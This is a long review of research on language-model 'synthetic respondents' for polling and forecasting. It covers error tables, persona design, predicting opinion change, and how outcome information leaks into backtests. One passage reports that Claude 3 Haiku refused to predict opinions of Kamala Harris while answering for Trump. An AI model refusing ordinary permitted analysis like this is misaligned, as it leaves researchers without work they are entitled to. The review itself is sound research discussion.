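Yu and colleagues compared three ways of simulating presidential votes. The simplest gave the model only a persona's demographics. Another added both parties' policies and the candidates' biographies. The most elaborate first had the model place the persona on a scale from very liberal to very conservative, then included that placement when asking how the persona would vote. The table gives the average error of OpenAI's GPT-4o in the Republican share of the two-party vote, weighted across 21 states for 2020 and the 11 most competitive states for 2024.

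| Information in the prompt | 2020 error | 2024 error |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 22.78 | 21.35 |
| Demographics and political context | 14.97 | 25.96 |
| Demographics, context and inferred ideology | 5.24 | 3.49 |

Adding political context alone reduced the error for 2020 but increased it for 2024, when the simulation was far too Democratic. With Meta's Llama 3.1, adding it roughly halved the 2024 error, from 19.97 to 10.23. Giving personas more information about the candidates therefore won't necessarily help, even if it helped for the previous election or in another model.

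Inferring ideology helped in every comparison. Yu and colleagues credit dividing the task into steps, but inferring ideology presumably also stops the model from treating nearly everyone as a Democrat. Still, an error of 3.49 points in a party's share means an error of about seven points in the margin. The choice of model also mattered. The most elaborate method missed by 10.66 points with Qwen and 14.57 with DeepSeek, two Chinese models. The researchers published after the 2024 election, so they could see which version matched the result.

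They also tried the method on participants in the American National Election Studies, which makes it possible to compare changes between elections. The figures are Republican shares of the vote.

| | 2016 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey participants | 47.7% | 41.2% | −6.5 |
| Demographics only | 63.25% | 30.14% | −33.11 |
| With political context | 66.38% | 10.02% | −56.36 |
| With ideology | 46.84% | 46.79% | −0.05 |

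The paper's text describes the two lowest 2020 figures as Democratic support, but they fit its formula and baseline only as Republican shares. The simpler versions greatly exaggerated a modest decline. The version that included ideology came much closer to the actual levels but missed the decline. The comparison is rough because the 2020 data lacked some demographic variables. Still, a researcher who picked the most accurate version for 2016 would have picked one that showed almost no change over the next four years.

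### Checking current opinion first

Estimating current opinion is easier than forecasting change, and researchers can test it immediately by asking people and the simulation the same questions. If the answers match, the model may only have learned the usual level of opinion from years of published polls. A mismatch is more informative, particularly when the size of the error varies between questions and no single correction would remove it.

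Verasight began its tests in 2025 with 1,500 real people and a synthetic version of each. The researchers used six OpenAI models, which Futurism lists as three versions of GPT-4.1, two of GPT-4o, and o4-mini. Depending on the model, the simulation missed the real percentages for Trump's approval and the generic ballot by 4 to 23 points, according to the extract in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). The best model still overstated disapproval of Trump. On a less familiar question, whether to limit local zoning rules to allow more homes, the simulation put the wrong side ahead.

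Questions outside politics were harder to simulate. Morris and Leff's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (2026) used questions submitted by pollsters and market researchers. Verasight asked 2,000 adults these questions and had GPT-5.2 answer for the same people. The average error was 14.5 points across 52 questions on health, education, technology, politics and other subjects.

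THESEUS did much better, with an average error of 6.6 points over its 16 political questions, but the average conceals a wide range.

| Question | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Generic ballot | 1.8 |
| Trump approval | 2.1 |
| Use of taxpayers' money on the Iran operation | 4.6 |
| New tariffs | 5.3 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Taxes, spending and the deficit | 11.0 |
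| Awareness of the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The results on the generic ballot and Trump's approval are impressive. Even a random poll of 1,000 people would be off by about 1.3 points on average for an answer that half the public would give. But the generic ballot had three possible answers, and an average error of 1.8 points across them could mean an error of up to 5.4 points in the margin between the parties. Polls are also most plentiful on these questions, so a simulation has least to add.

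The comparison somewhat favored the simulation because the same interviews supplied the correct answers, the personas' party and ideology, and the weighting targets. The model never saw the correct answers. Morris and colleagues attribute about 3.6 points of the average error to filling in the personas' political traits and the other 3.0 to the language model's answers. If so, more than half of the error would have remained even with a perfect language model.

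The questions on Venezuela and Iran are especially relevant to forecasting because both events happened after GPT-5.4's training text ended. The strike on Venezuela came first, and the Iran war began eight weeks later. The model's estimate of how many people had heard about the strike was far off, but its estimate of how many thought the Iran operation was a good use of public money was reasonably close. Opinion on a president's war largely follows party, which the personas included. How much attention an event gets is harder to infer from party, and an event that few people notice is unlikely to shift many votes.

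In a 2026 test, six Pew Research Center researchers built digital twins from profile information and compared the twins' answers with high-quality polls. They examined topical questions, factual knowledge and the choice of AI model separately. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Pew conducts surveys and considers interviewing people essential to measuring opinion, so it is not neutral, though it doesn't sell a competing simulation. The large errors for Republicans fit the strong Democratic lean that Yu and colleagues found with their simpler prompts.

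Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) found similar problems in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, which compared 18 language models with a large American election survey. Accuracy differed substantially between models, subgroup estimates were weak, and small changes in the wording of the instructions had severe effects.

### Low variance and changing models

An earlier study had shown that accurate averages can hide other faults. In 2024 Bisbee and colleagues published an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 played participants in the American National Election Studies and rated social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from cold to warm. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the synthetic respondents differed too little from one another. The relationships between traits and ratings were also often wrong. *AI-generated survey data* reports that 48% of the coefficients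 in a regression were wrong. About a third of those had the wrong sign, so that, for example, a trait associated with warmer ratings among real people was associated with colder ratings among synthetic respondents.

Bisbee and colleagues also got significantly different answers when they repeated the same prompt three months later. They used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now obsolete, but the problem affects anyone who tracks opinion with a model that its developer can update. An update in the middle of a campaign could be mistaken for a shift in voters' opinions. A careful builder would use one version throughout or, if the developer plans to withdraw it, run the old and new versions side by side beforehand to measure the difference.

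### Exaggerated and flattened groups

Studies disagree about whether language models make groups of voters too different from one another or too alike. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that Pew's synthetic respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and gave some answers almost unanimously. In the 2020 simulation by Yu and colleagues, men favoured the Republicans by 47.6 points, whereas the real gap was two points. THESEUS made the parties too alike, with Republicans who were too Democratic and Democrats who were too Republican. The average errors were 11.7 and 13.8 points, respectively.

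How the researchers collected the answers explains part of this. In Verasight's January 2026 test, the model had to commit to one answer per person, and the published tables show both faults. One question asked how often people had found it easy to get healthcare. About a third of real people in every income group said "usually". In the simulation, nobody with an income under $50,000 gave that answer, but 96% of those above $150,000 did. On the importance of an undergraduate degree, all the synthetic respondents chose "somewhat important", against 43% of real people, so every difference between groups vanished. With only one answer per person, the gap between rich and poor becomes enormous when the most likely answer changes with income and disappears when it doesn't.

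THESEUS used probabilities, which should reduce this effect, so its flattened party differences may have another cause. Morris and colleagues predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate models, so some personas probably received combinations that are rare among real voters, such as a Republican with liberal views. Including these personas in the average would pull the simulated Republicans towards the middle. The researchers do not test this, but it would explain why the flattening affected parties and not, for example, Black voters, whose race came directly from the census.

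Errors in different groups can cancel in the national total and still distort an estimate of change. Suppose that, in the worked example, the simulation puts A's support at 69% among the under-40s, nine points too high, and at 33% among the over-65s, seven points too low. The total is still correct at 49.3%, so a forecaster who checked only the total would not notice the errors. But when turnout among the under-40s rises to 55%, the simulated margin moves by 3.4 points, almost twice the true 1.8.

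### The sellers' reply

Companies that sell simulations can reasonably reply that most of these tests used general-purpose models and fairly simple personas, and that a better-funded system with private data might do better. StatSocial makes this kind of claim in its *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2*. The company says it grounds its twins in the behaviour, interests and demographics of more than 150 million American adults. It reports an average error of 3.3 points over more than 40 studies, about half that of THESEUS, and describes this as better than typical online panels that anyone can join.

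For the 2024 presidential election, StatSocial compares a simulated 49.2% for Trump and 49.1% for Kamala Harris with results of 49.9% and 48.4%. Each share is off by 0.7 points, so the margin is off by 1.4, which would be very good for a poll. The estimate counts as a forecast only if the company fixed it before the election. The 3.3-point average also depends heavily on which questions it includes, because THESEUS's error ranged from 1.8 to 12.8 points.

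Some of the evidence for commercial simulations concerns shopping. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study by Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs, a consultancy. The researchers used 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had rated ideas for new products, and their synthetic consumers achieved about 90% of the reliability of the human surveys. Popular AI points out that the study measured what people said they might buy and did not check what they bought. Ranking products also differs from estimating a vote share, where a few points can decide the outcome.

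By June 2026 even Gallup, one of the oldest polling companies, had begun to research whether it could use synthetic respondents. THESEUS was partly an attempt to answer the sellers' objection, and its results give little reason to expect that spending more on language models alone would be enough. Morris and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 did about as well as its smaller version and that combining GPT with Anthropic's Claude left the error almost unchanged. In November, a Verasight simulation missed the margins in 14 Senate races by more than the polls did. Private data might still help, and a company could show this by publishing its simulated answers to new questions before a pollster asks the public the same questions.

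## Giving simulated voters new information and testing whether they move as people do

A simulation that matches today's polls may still be useless for forecasting, because a simulation that never changed would also match them until opinion moved. To forecast a shift before pollsters publish it, the model needs information about the cause, such as a news report or a rise in petrol prices. It must then change the simulated opinions of the right groups by the right amount, without changing anyone else's.

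The British mini-budget of 2022 would have been an easy case for a simulation, because the news was immediately public and the direction of the reaction was predictable. It would be much harder to forecast the decline of a party that slowly loses the trust of one group of voters, for reasons they discuss mostly among themselves.

### Shifts that leave no trace

The election forecaster Nate Silver objects that a simulation will miss exactly this kind of shift. A model may guess reasonably well what a young Black man who voted for Trump would say, since it can draw on past votes and on polls of similar people. But if opinion changes within that group, Silver argues, nobody will detect the change without reaching its members. He concludes that cheaper modelling makes original interviews more valuable. (His own forecasts depend on polls.)

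Ben Warner, a co-founder of Electric Twin, which sells synthetic audiences, argues that a better-funded system may succeed where academics have failed. His company averages several predictions for each synthetic respondent, made with different models and instructions. Averaging may improve accuracy, but it can't supply information that none of the models received. Warner himself says that asking people how they will vote would probably be more accurate than using other data.

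The sellers' better argument is that people usually change their minds for a reason, and that the reason is often public. If so, a model trained on what voters read could infer much of the change without a poll. Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*. They took BERT, an early language model trained only on Wikipedia and books, and trained copies of it further on a week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or NPR. They then turned survey questions into sentences with a missing word. For a sentence about closing most businesses, they measured how much the extra training had changed the probability that the missing word was "necessary".

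These scores correlated 0.46 with the share of each outlet's audience that gave the answer in Pew surveys between March and June 2020, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the news. The scores were also more informative about audiences that followed the outbreak closely.

For consumer confidence, the same method's correlation was only 0.10, and the results varied with the type of question. The correlation was 0.38 for questions about how the wider economy had been doing, but negative for questions about how people's own circumstances had changed. News coverage contains a lot of information about how people see the country, but it can't show which households are struggling, for example because they have fallen behind on the rent.

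The correlations combine many questions and audiences, so they mostly show whether the model ranked answers correctly, which is easier than predicting change. Chu and colleagues also used models trained on the New York Times to track one answer week by week. The predicted share of the newspaper's readers who considered the virus a minor threat fell from about 45% in late January 2020 to about 25% over the following months, in line with the surveys. But those surveys began in March, so they can't be used to check the estimate for January, when an early signal would have been valuable.

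### Ways to update a persona

The simplest way to update a persona is to add recent news to its description and ask again. But a voter misses or ignores most headlines, while a model processes every headline it receives, and including one suggests that it matters. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reduces a related problem with ConsumerSim, a system that simulates the households behind the University of Michigan's monthly index of consumer sentiment. The model was much better at judging which way the economy had moved than at judging how people felt about it. The RMSE was 24.5 index points when simulated households rated one month's economic news on its own, and 3.8 when they compared two undated snapshots of the economy, 30 days apart, and said which was better.

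A builder can also let the model search for news. The search may find a local story the builder would have missed, but it will also find polls, which the simulation may then simply follow.

Many builders restrict each persona to news that such a person would plausibly see. Aaru does this, and Jonaitis and colleagues gave some of their personas current news for the 2026 House elections. ConsumerSim gave a third of its households economic figures and news, a third only the figures and a third only the news. Choosing what news each persona sees is mostly guesswork, since few surveys record what people read. In the Pew data, 59% of people who relied mainly on the New York Times got their news mostly online, but only 22% of those who relied mainly on Fox News did, so a model trained on Fox's website is a poor substitute for its audience.

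Memory is meant to keep a persona consistent between interviews. Each ConsumerSim household keeps its previous answer unless the comparison of snapshots suggests a change. Even then, the base probability that it changes its answer is only 30% for a change classed as large and 2.25% for a small one. Some inertia is realistic. When Lin and colleagues interviewed 1,034 real Americans every four weeks, 68% to 85% gave the same answer to a given question as in the previous interview. But a simulation with memory also carries its mistakes forward. ConsumerSim limits this by resetting its households each month to match the last published index, so it still needs the survey.

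Other builders let personas influence one another, since people often hear political news from friends. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) puts language models through the same stages as its human participants, who state a belief, revise it in response to information and then choose whom to follow. This kind of simulation needs a realistic social network as well as realistic voters, and builders rarely have data on who talks to whom or who listens. Personas that all run on the same model may also reach false agreement, because each one receives the model's biases repeated by apparently independent neighbours.

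The most dependable update is fresh survey data. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* describes simulated responses as an unreliable replacement for people, and mainly studies using model predictions alongside human data. A pollster might interview a small sample of voters every week and use a model to estimate, from any shift in their answers, how opinion has moved among similar voters who weren't interviewed. This would partly answer Silver's objection. But the early warning would come from the interviews, so the pollster would have to conduct them sooner than its competitors.

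### Language models during the 2024 campaign

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) tests whether language models follow opinion through a campaign. It uses an archive of answers from about a dozen models that researchers questioned almost every day during the 2024 presidential race. Each model predicted what percentage of voters in the November exit poll would view Kamala Harris favourably, view her unfavourably or skip the question, and did the same for Trump. The models did not play individual voters. Some could search the internet.

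Parikh and colleagues compared the predictions with five polls chosen at random from a large archive. Ipsos conducted one in late July, ABC News/Ipsos and Quinnipiac University each conducted one over the same five days in August, and Gallup and CNN conducted the other two in September and October.

All nine model versions that gave usable answers about Harris overestimated her favourability. The median prediction was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polling average. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o predicted well above 80%, although the polls showed favourable and unfavourable opinions nearly level. The errors for Trump were mostly between 5 and 10 points, and their direction depended on the poll. The predictions also varied much less between models for Trump than for Harris.

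The researchers suggest that training text contained a decade of varied coverage of Trump but far less of Harris as a presidential candidate. If they are right, models will be least reliable on new candidates, about whom many voters have not yet formed a firm opinion.

Internet access brought no consistent gain in accuracy. The versions with search changed their answers more often but kept the same biases. Many models gave the same answer about Harris for several days before changing it. On Trump, GPT-4o never changed its answer, while Claude Sonnet with internet access changed its answer almost daily. This result casts some doubt on the proposal by Schneier and colleagues that simulated voters look up the news.

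The study provides better evidence about the level of opinion than about changes in it. Its five polls come from four periods and from pollsters with different methods and populations, so they cannot show whether a model's predictions shifted before or after public opinion did. The models were also asked to predict an exit poll on a fixed date, and a good forecaster might keep the same prediction for November while the weekly polls fluctuated. That would justify GPT-4o's constant prediction for Trump, but not its error of more than 30 points on Harris.

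Claude 3 Haiku predicted opinions of Trump but refused to predict opinions of Harris, and two other models gave no usable figures for either. Parikh and colleagues point out that the models that did answer may be the overconfident ones. All of these models are now old, and the researchers asked simple questions and did not try to correct the results. A company could do better by calibrating against past polls, but it would need to show that a correction for one candidate also works for the next.

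### Predicting the effect of a message

The most encouraging evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 such experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate the answers of people who saw each message and people who didn't, and used the difference between the two as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as good as forecasts by people.

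The method may succeed partly because it compares simulated people with other simulated people. If the model makes both groups four points too liberal, the error cancels when one result is subtracted from the other, as a constant error does between two polls. The economist Steve Bickley, commenting on a later version of the study published in *Nature*, calls the predictions surprisingly good but cautions against assuming that a system understands human responses because it can predict them.

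A correlation measures whether the model gets the pattern of effects right, and it can be high even if every predicted effect is far too large. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) reports an example. It repeated a survey experiment in which Americans read a news item about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus and then gave their views on federal spending. With Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese model, ordinary demographic personas reproduced the pattern of effects with a correlation of 0.85, as in the larger study. But on the topic of the news item, the personas moved by 0.64 standard deviations on average, while real people moved by 0.10.

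At that rate, if a debate really moved the margin by two points, the personas would forecast a shift of about 13 points. Guessing that the news had no effect would probably have been more accurate than the personas' forecasts. They might still help a campaign that only wants to know which of two advertisements works better.

A forecaster could try dividing every simulated effect by about six, but the exaggeration varied with the type of persona and was smaller with Google's Gemma 4, whose demographic personas moved by 0.45 standard deviations. The right divisor may also vary with the kind of news, so the forecaster would have to estimate it from many real events.

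Campaigns also differ from survey experiments in ways that should make real effects smaller. A participant reads the whole message and usually answers straight afterwards, whereas a voter may never see it, may hear the other side's response the same evening, or may forget it within a week. Field experiments, which test messages in people's ordinary lives, would be a better guide. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) have begun to study whether models can predict the results of field experiments in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, but these experiments are expensive and slow, so there are fewer to test against.

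### Personas that are too partisan or too changeable

Before attributing a simulated shift to the news, the builder of a simulation needs to know how much the personas' answers change without any. Bang and colleagues studied this with three American surveys and three models. In the main survey, 622 people answered 14 questions on subjects such as climate policy, taxes and veterans' care, and most of them answered again ten days later.

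The ordinary personas were too partisan. Their opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as those of real people, depending on the model and survey, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers as it did in real people's. Many real people hold a mix of liberal and conservative views. In 2024, for example, some voters in Arizona and Nevada chose Trump and also voted to expand abortion rights. A simulation with few such voters will understate how many people a campaign could win over. It may also show people changing their views on everything in response to news about one issue.

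OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced of the three models, was the most extreme on every measure. A newer model may not solve the problem either. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared successive releases within ten families of models, using a survey of Lithuanian employees about work rather than politics. In five families the newest release reproduced the human answers less well than an earlier one, and in none was it clearly better.

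Builders usually respond to rigid personas by adding variety, for instance with life stories, instructions to avoid stereotypes, or a setting that makes the model choose less likely answers more often. With Qwen, this made the personas too changeable. Real people switched sides on an issue between the two interviews in 8.1% of cases, and some of them had presumably changed their minds. The seven types of conventional persona that the researchers selected for comparison switched sides in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, even though they received no new information.

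This is spurious change, and its effect on a forecast depends on the number of personas. If a share *s* of *n* personas switch at random, equally in both directions, the standard error of the change in a candidate's support is

√(*s* / *n*).

With 1,000 personas and a switching rate of 16%, the random variation is about 1.3 points, or 2.5 on the margin. Simulating more personas reduces it, as does averaging the model's probabilities instead of drawing one answer from each persona. But in a group of only 50 personas, it is 5.7 points, or 11 on the margin. A simulation builder looking for an early shift among young Black Trump voters could therefore mistake this noise for one in almost any week.

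Random answers can also move the total in one direction. Suppose a candidate has 70% support in a group, and adding news makes the prompt so long that one persona in ten picks at random between two options. Support falls to 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50%, or 68%. The builder might attribute the two-point fall to the content of the news, when the length of the prompt caused it.

Rigid personas cause a different kind of error, especially if the model always picks the most likely answer. Suppose a candidate's real support in a group falls from 60% to 55%, then to 51% and 49%. If the group's personas are identical, all of them support the candidate in the first three periods and none do in the fourth. The simulation shows no change while real support falls nine points, then shows a drop from 100% to 0% when real support falls two more.

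Bang and colleagues propose giving each persona stable traits: a level of interest in politics, a set of personal values, and a statement of where it is more liberal or more conservative than most people with similar politics. Personas with less interest in politics deviate more often from the views typical of their politics. The researchers then sharpen the model's probabilities so that each persona gives its preferred answer more consistently, and adjust the results to match survey totals within each party.

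With Qwen, these personas switched sides in 7.4% of cases, close to the human rate, and the correlation between unrelated issues was only about 10% too high. They still overreacted to the news items by a factor of four to five, but less than the ordinary personas did. With Gemma, the same settings produced a switching rate of 0.4%. The amount of movement in a simulated panel therefore depends heavily on the model and the builder's settings. A seller who reports that 5% of simulated voters changed sides after a speech should also report how many changed sides between two runs without the speech.

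### Comparing predicted changes with real ones

Repeated surveys provide a more direct test, because researchers can compare a simulated change with a real one. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) used annual surveys, from 2017 to 2025 except 2020, of staff who monitor organisations' computer security. Seven models estimated the percentage of staff giving each answer in each year. Their estimates barely changed when researchers repeated a question, but they did not follow the real changes between years. The models did no better on years covered by their training text. They were mostly old or small and received no news from the years in question, so the study mainly shows that telling a model the date isn't enough for it to track changes in survey answers.

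ConsumerSim, which received news along with prices, unemployment figures and other data, offers the most detailed test of predicted change. Lin and colleagues ran it for all 147 months from July 2014 to September 2026. Its root-mean-square error was 3.69 points, compared with 4.20 for a baseline that assumed no change. Its predicted monthly changes had a correlation of 0.48 with the real ones, compared with 0.37 when the same language model received the same information but did not simulate households.

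The advantage was smaller in the months from January 2023 on, which the researchers had not used to choose the system's settings. In those months, the system's RMSE was 3.99, compared with 4.27 for the no-change baseline and 4.03 for a standard statistical method that used only past values of the index. Similar simulations for the European Union and Japan outperformed the alternatives more clearly in the same period.

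Large movements matter most for early detection. The researchers report that ConsumerSim captured 46% of the ten largest monthly changes in the American index, compared with 8% for the best conventional method. But most of ConsumerSim's success came from two months at the start of the pandemic.

| Months | Average change in the index | ConsumerSim's average error |
|---|---|---|
| March and April 2020 | 14.6 | 4.0 |
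| The other eight | 8.8 | 7.4 |

In the other eight months, predicting no change would have given an average error of 8.8 points, and ConsumerSim's error was only about a sixth smaller. In June 2025, the index rose by 8.5 points after a truce over tariffs, and the simulation was off by 8.4 points. The system detected a heavily covered economic shutdown but mostly missed more ordinary changes.

ConsumerSim's estimates also arrive late. It gives its simulated households interview dates spread across the real survey's interviewing period and uses information available up to those dates. Its final estimate can therefore come before the survey's publication, but hardly before its interviews. ConsumerSim also produces weekly estimates, which would be earlier. Because the official index is monthly, the paper checks them against share prices, which is a weak test of what households thought.

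The language model could often identify the month from the undated headlines and prices, so Lin and colleagues also tested the system on events that happened after the model's training text ended. They recruited American adults online and interviewed them in late September, late October and late November 2026. About half dropped out, leaving 1,034 for the analysis. Each persona began with one person's September answers. The simulation then updated those answers using the news published before each later round, but none of the person's later answers. The researchers had registered the main comparison in advance.

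During the second interval, the Democrats won control of Congress and share prices fell. The table shows the changes, in index points, for the five gaps between groups that changed by a statistically significant amount over the eight weeks. A positive figure means the first group became more optimistic relative to the second.

| Gap | Real change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | +11.2 | +18.3 |
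| Democrats and independents | +7.6 | +10.9 |
| Shareholders and everyone else | −5.2 | −7.8 |
| People with at least six months' savings and people with less than one month's | −7.7 | −6.4 |
| Men and women | −5.3 | −3.6 |

The simulation got the direction right in all five cases, and in 13 of the 14 comparisons. Predicted and real changes correlated at 0.93 across the 14 comparisons, and at 0.77 without the three between parties. This is good evidence that a model can predict which groups a public event will affect, even when the event is not in its training text. The simulation exaggerated the party gaps by roughly half, which fits the excessive partisanship that Bang and colleagues found. An election forecast also needs the overall level, which can be wrong even when a gap is right.

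Predictions for individuals were much weaker. After controlling for people's starting answers, the correlation between predicted and real changes was 0.089 over the eight weeks. It was almost exactly zero in the quiet first interval and about zero among people who followed economic news less than once a week. Silver's objection applies especially to these people, because their reasons for changing their minds are unlikely to be in the headlines.

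The panel measured views of the economy, which partisans often revise when power changes hands. The simulation received the election result before predicting the reaction. Voting intention is probably harder to predict, because it usually moves less and no published statistic tracks its causes as petrol prices and unemployment do for consumer confidence.

Very few studies score predicted change. Most, including Pew's test with topical questions, compare a simulation with a single survey. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) describes language models as weak at modelling sequences over time. It identifies only one open competition to predict the results of a study that follows the same people over time, which concerned the lives of disadvantaged children. Tests with predictions fixed in advance are starting to appear, such as *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey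 Questions?* (2026), although that paper is about designing questionnaires. None of these studies measures whether movements in a dated series of simulated voting intentions predict movements in later polls.

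## Keeping the outcome out of the forecast

The quickest way to produce such a series would be to rerun an old campaign. A researcher could tell a model that the date is September 1, 2024, have it play voters for each day until the election, and compare shifts in the simulated voters' answers with shifts in that autumn's polls. This kind of test, called a backtest, takes hours, whereas a forecast of a future election takes months to check. But information about the outcome can reach the model through its training text, its search results or the design of the test, and this contamination can make a simulation with no predictive value look accurate.

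### Results in the training text

A model released in 2026 was trained on many articles about who won the 2024 US presidential election, which groups changed sides and why. These articles can improve its forecast even if it never reproduces the result. If its training text often mentions that young men moved towards Trump, its personas of young men will probably lean that way, even when the prompt gives a date before the move.

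The usual precaution is to test a model only on events after its training cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that published cutoffs are not guarantees. Developers publish them to tell users when answers may be out of date, and a cutoff may cover only the main stage of training, while the data for later stages is more recent. One version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and answered that there was no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of their meeting, November 15. (The researchers concede that this may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October.)

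Developers can also put recent facts into the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's cutoff. Paleka and colleagues suggest using only events from at least a few months after the stated cutoff or, more strictly, only those after the model's release.

### Later pages in search results

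A simulation that searches for news can find the outcome even if its model has a safe cutoff. To prevent this, builders usually ask the search engine for pages published before a given date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this method on 393 questions with known answers from the forecasting website Metaculus. They used Google to collect about 100 pages per question, limited to dates before the question opened, and had a language model judge what each page revealed. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained strong evidence from after the date limit, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

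Some publishers had updated old pages without changing their dates. A database of missile launches first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. The text of a 2016 article contained no later information, but a box of related stories beside it reported a North Korean launch in December 2023, which answered the forecasting question. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal an outcome. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and listed no war made it easy to infer that none had begun by 2024.

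The researchers then had a model forecast 93 of the questions. Using pages without later information, the model had a Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better), barely better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. Using the strongly leaking pages, it scored 0.11. The researchers had chosen questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller.

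Search results limited to old pages can still reflect hindsight, because a present-day search engine selects them. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the Capitol riot of 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute. In a backtest of the 2024 campaign, a search limited to pages from that spring might favour articles about Kamala Harris because she became the candidate months later.

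Stricter filters help but still miss some leaks. *OracleProto* (2026) describes a forecasting test that screens search results for later facts. In an audit of 10,000 results that had passed the screen, 137 (1.37%) still contained a later fact. If such leaks occur independently, a simulation that reads 50 results has about a 50% chance of encountering at least one. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching copies of web pages saved at the time.

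### Choices made after the outcome

Hindsight can also enter when researchers choose the test questions. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher in 2025 could use this question in a backtest only if its answer was already known. Because she would have turned 100 in 2026, including the question would reveal that she had died. Paleka and colleagues, who give this example, found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and 10% in another allowed this kind of deduction.

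Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event can reveal the outcome. In one such set, even simple classifiers answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Paleka and colleagues judged more than 90% of the questions in that set too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. A backtest limited to famous events that shifted opinion, such as the 2022 mini-budget, has a similar flaw because it leaves out events that had no effect on opinion.

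Builders can also adjust a simulation until it matches results they already have. In *Predicting Political Outcomes*, dbarkhuff candidly describes how this happened at Civly, which simulates voters in races with few or no polls. An early version picked the winner in 14 of 17 past Democratic congressional primaries in New York. The team then tested additions and kept those that improved its accuracy, such as fundraising data and simulated voters who choose a familiar name. It dropped ideological scores because they favoured progressives in races that moderates had won. These decisions may have been sensible, but they all relied on the results of the 17 races, so those races cannot test the finished system. Civly was right to then publish forecasts for the 2026 primaries the day before the vote.

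Selective publication has much the same effect. Suppose a seller runs 20 versions of a simulation whose errors on the margin are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of four points. The chance that at least one version lands within half a point of the result is 88%. If the seller publishes only that version, readers can't tell it from a real success.

### Repeating polls that were available at the time

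A model can legitimately repeat a September poll when forecasting a November vote, because any forecaster could have read the same poll. But if the forecast is accurate, the pollsters deserve part of the credit. In New York's 12th District, for example, public polls corrected Civly's assumption that celebrity and money would drive the vote.

Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem in tests that compare language models with human forecasters. A model that can find the human forecasts online can match them by copying. They propose giving the model those forecasts and scoring only its improvement on them. For elections, the regression test for added information serves the same purpose, but a backtest has to use the polling average as it stood on the day of the forecast. For example, a September forecast can't include a poll conducted in September but published in October.

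### Why the usual check for contamination fails

Researchers often look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier events, they suspect that its training text contained the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied this kind of check to questions whose answers the models should not have seen. For each of five leading models, they used only questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting test, that were settled at least 30 days after the model's cutoff. They measured how far each model's Brier score beat that of a human crowd, then compared this margin between the earlier and later halves of the period.

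Four of the five models (GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6) did significantly better on the earlier questions, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor would have concluded that they had memorized the answers, even though those answers did not exist when their training ended. Only MiniMax-M3 passed, and its questions covered the shortest period. When the researchers tested all five models on that period, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant.

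The likely reason is that a model's background information becomes outdated after its training cutoff. A model whose training text ends in September 2024 has recent information about that November's candidates, but it may lack even the names of the candidates in an election two years later.

Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone cannot distinguish a leak from this legitimate advantage, however many questions a researcher adds. Suppose a model's average Brier score is 0.10 on events before its cutoff. Without a leak, the score might have been anything from 0.10 to 1, the worst possible. The data cannot narrow that range, because nobody can observe how the model would have done without the leak. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff do not prove that a backtest is free of leaks.

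### What a partial leak is worth

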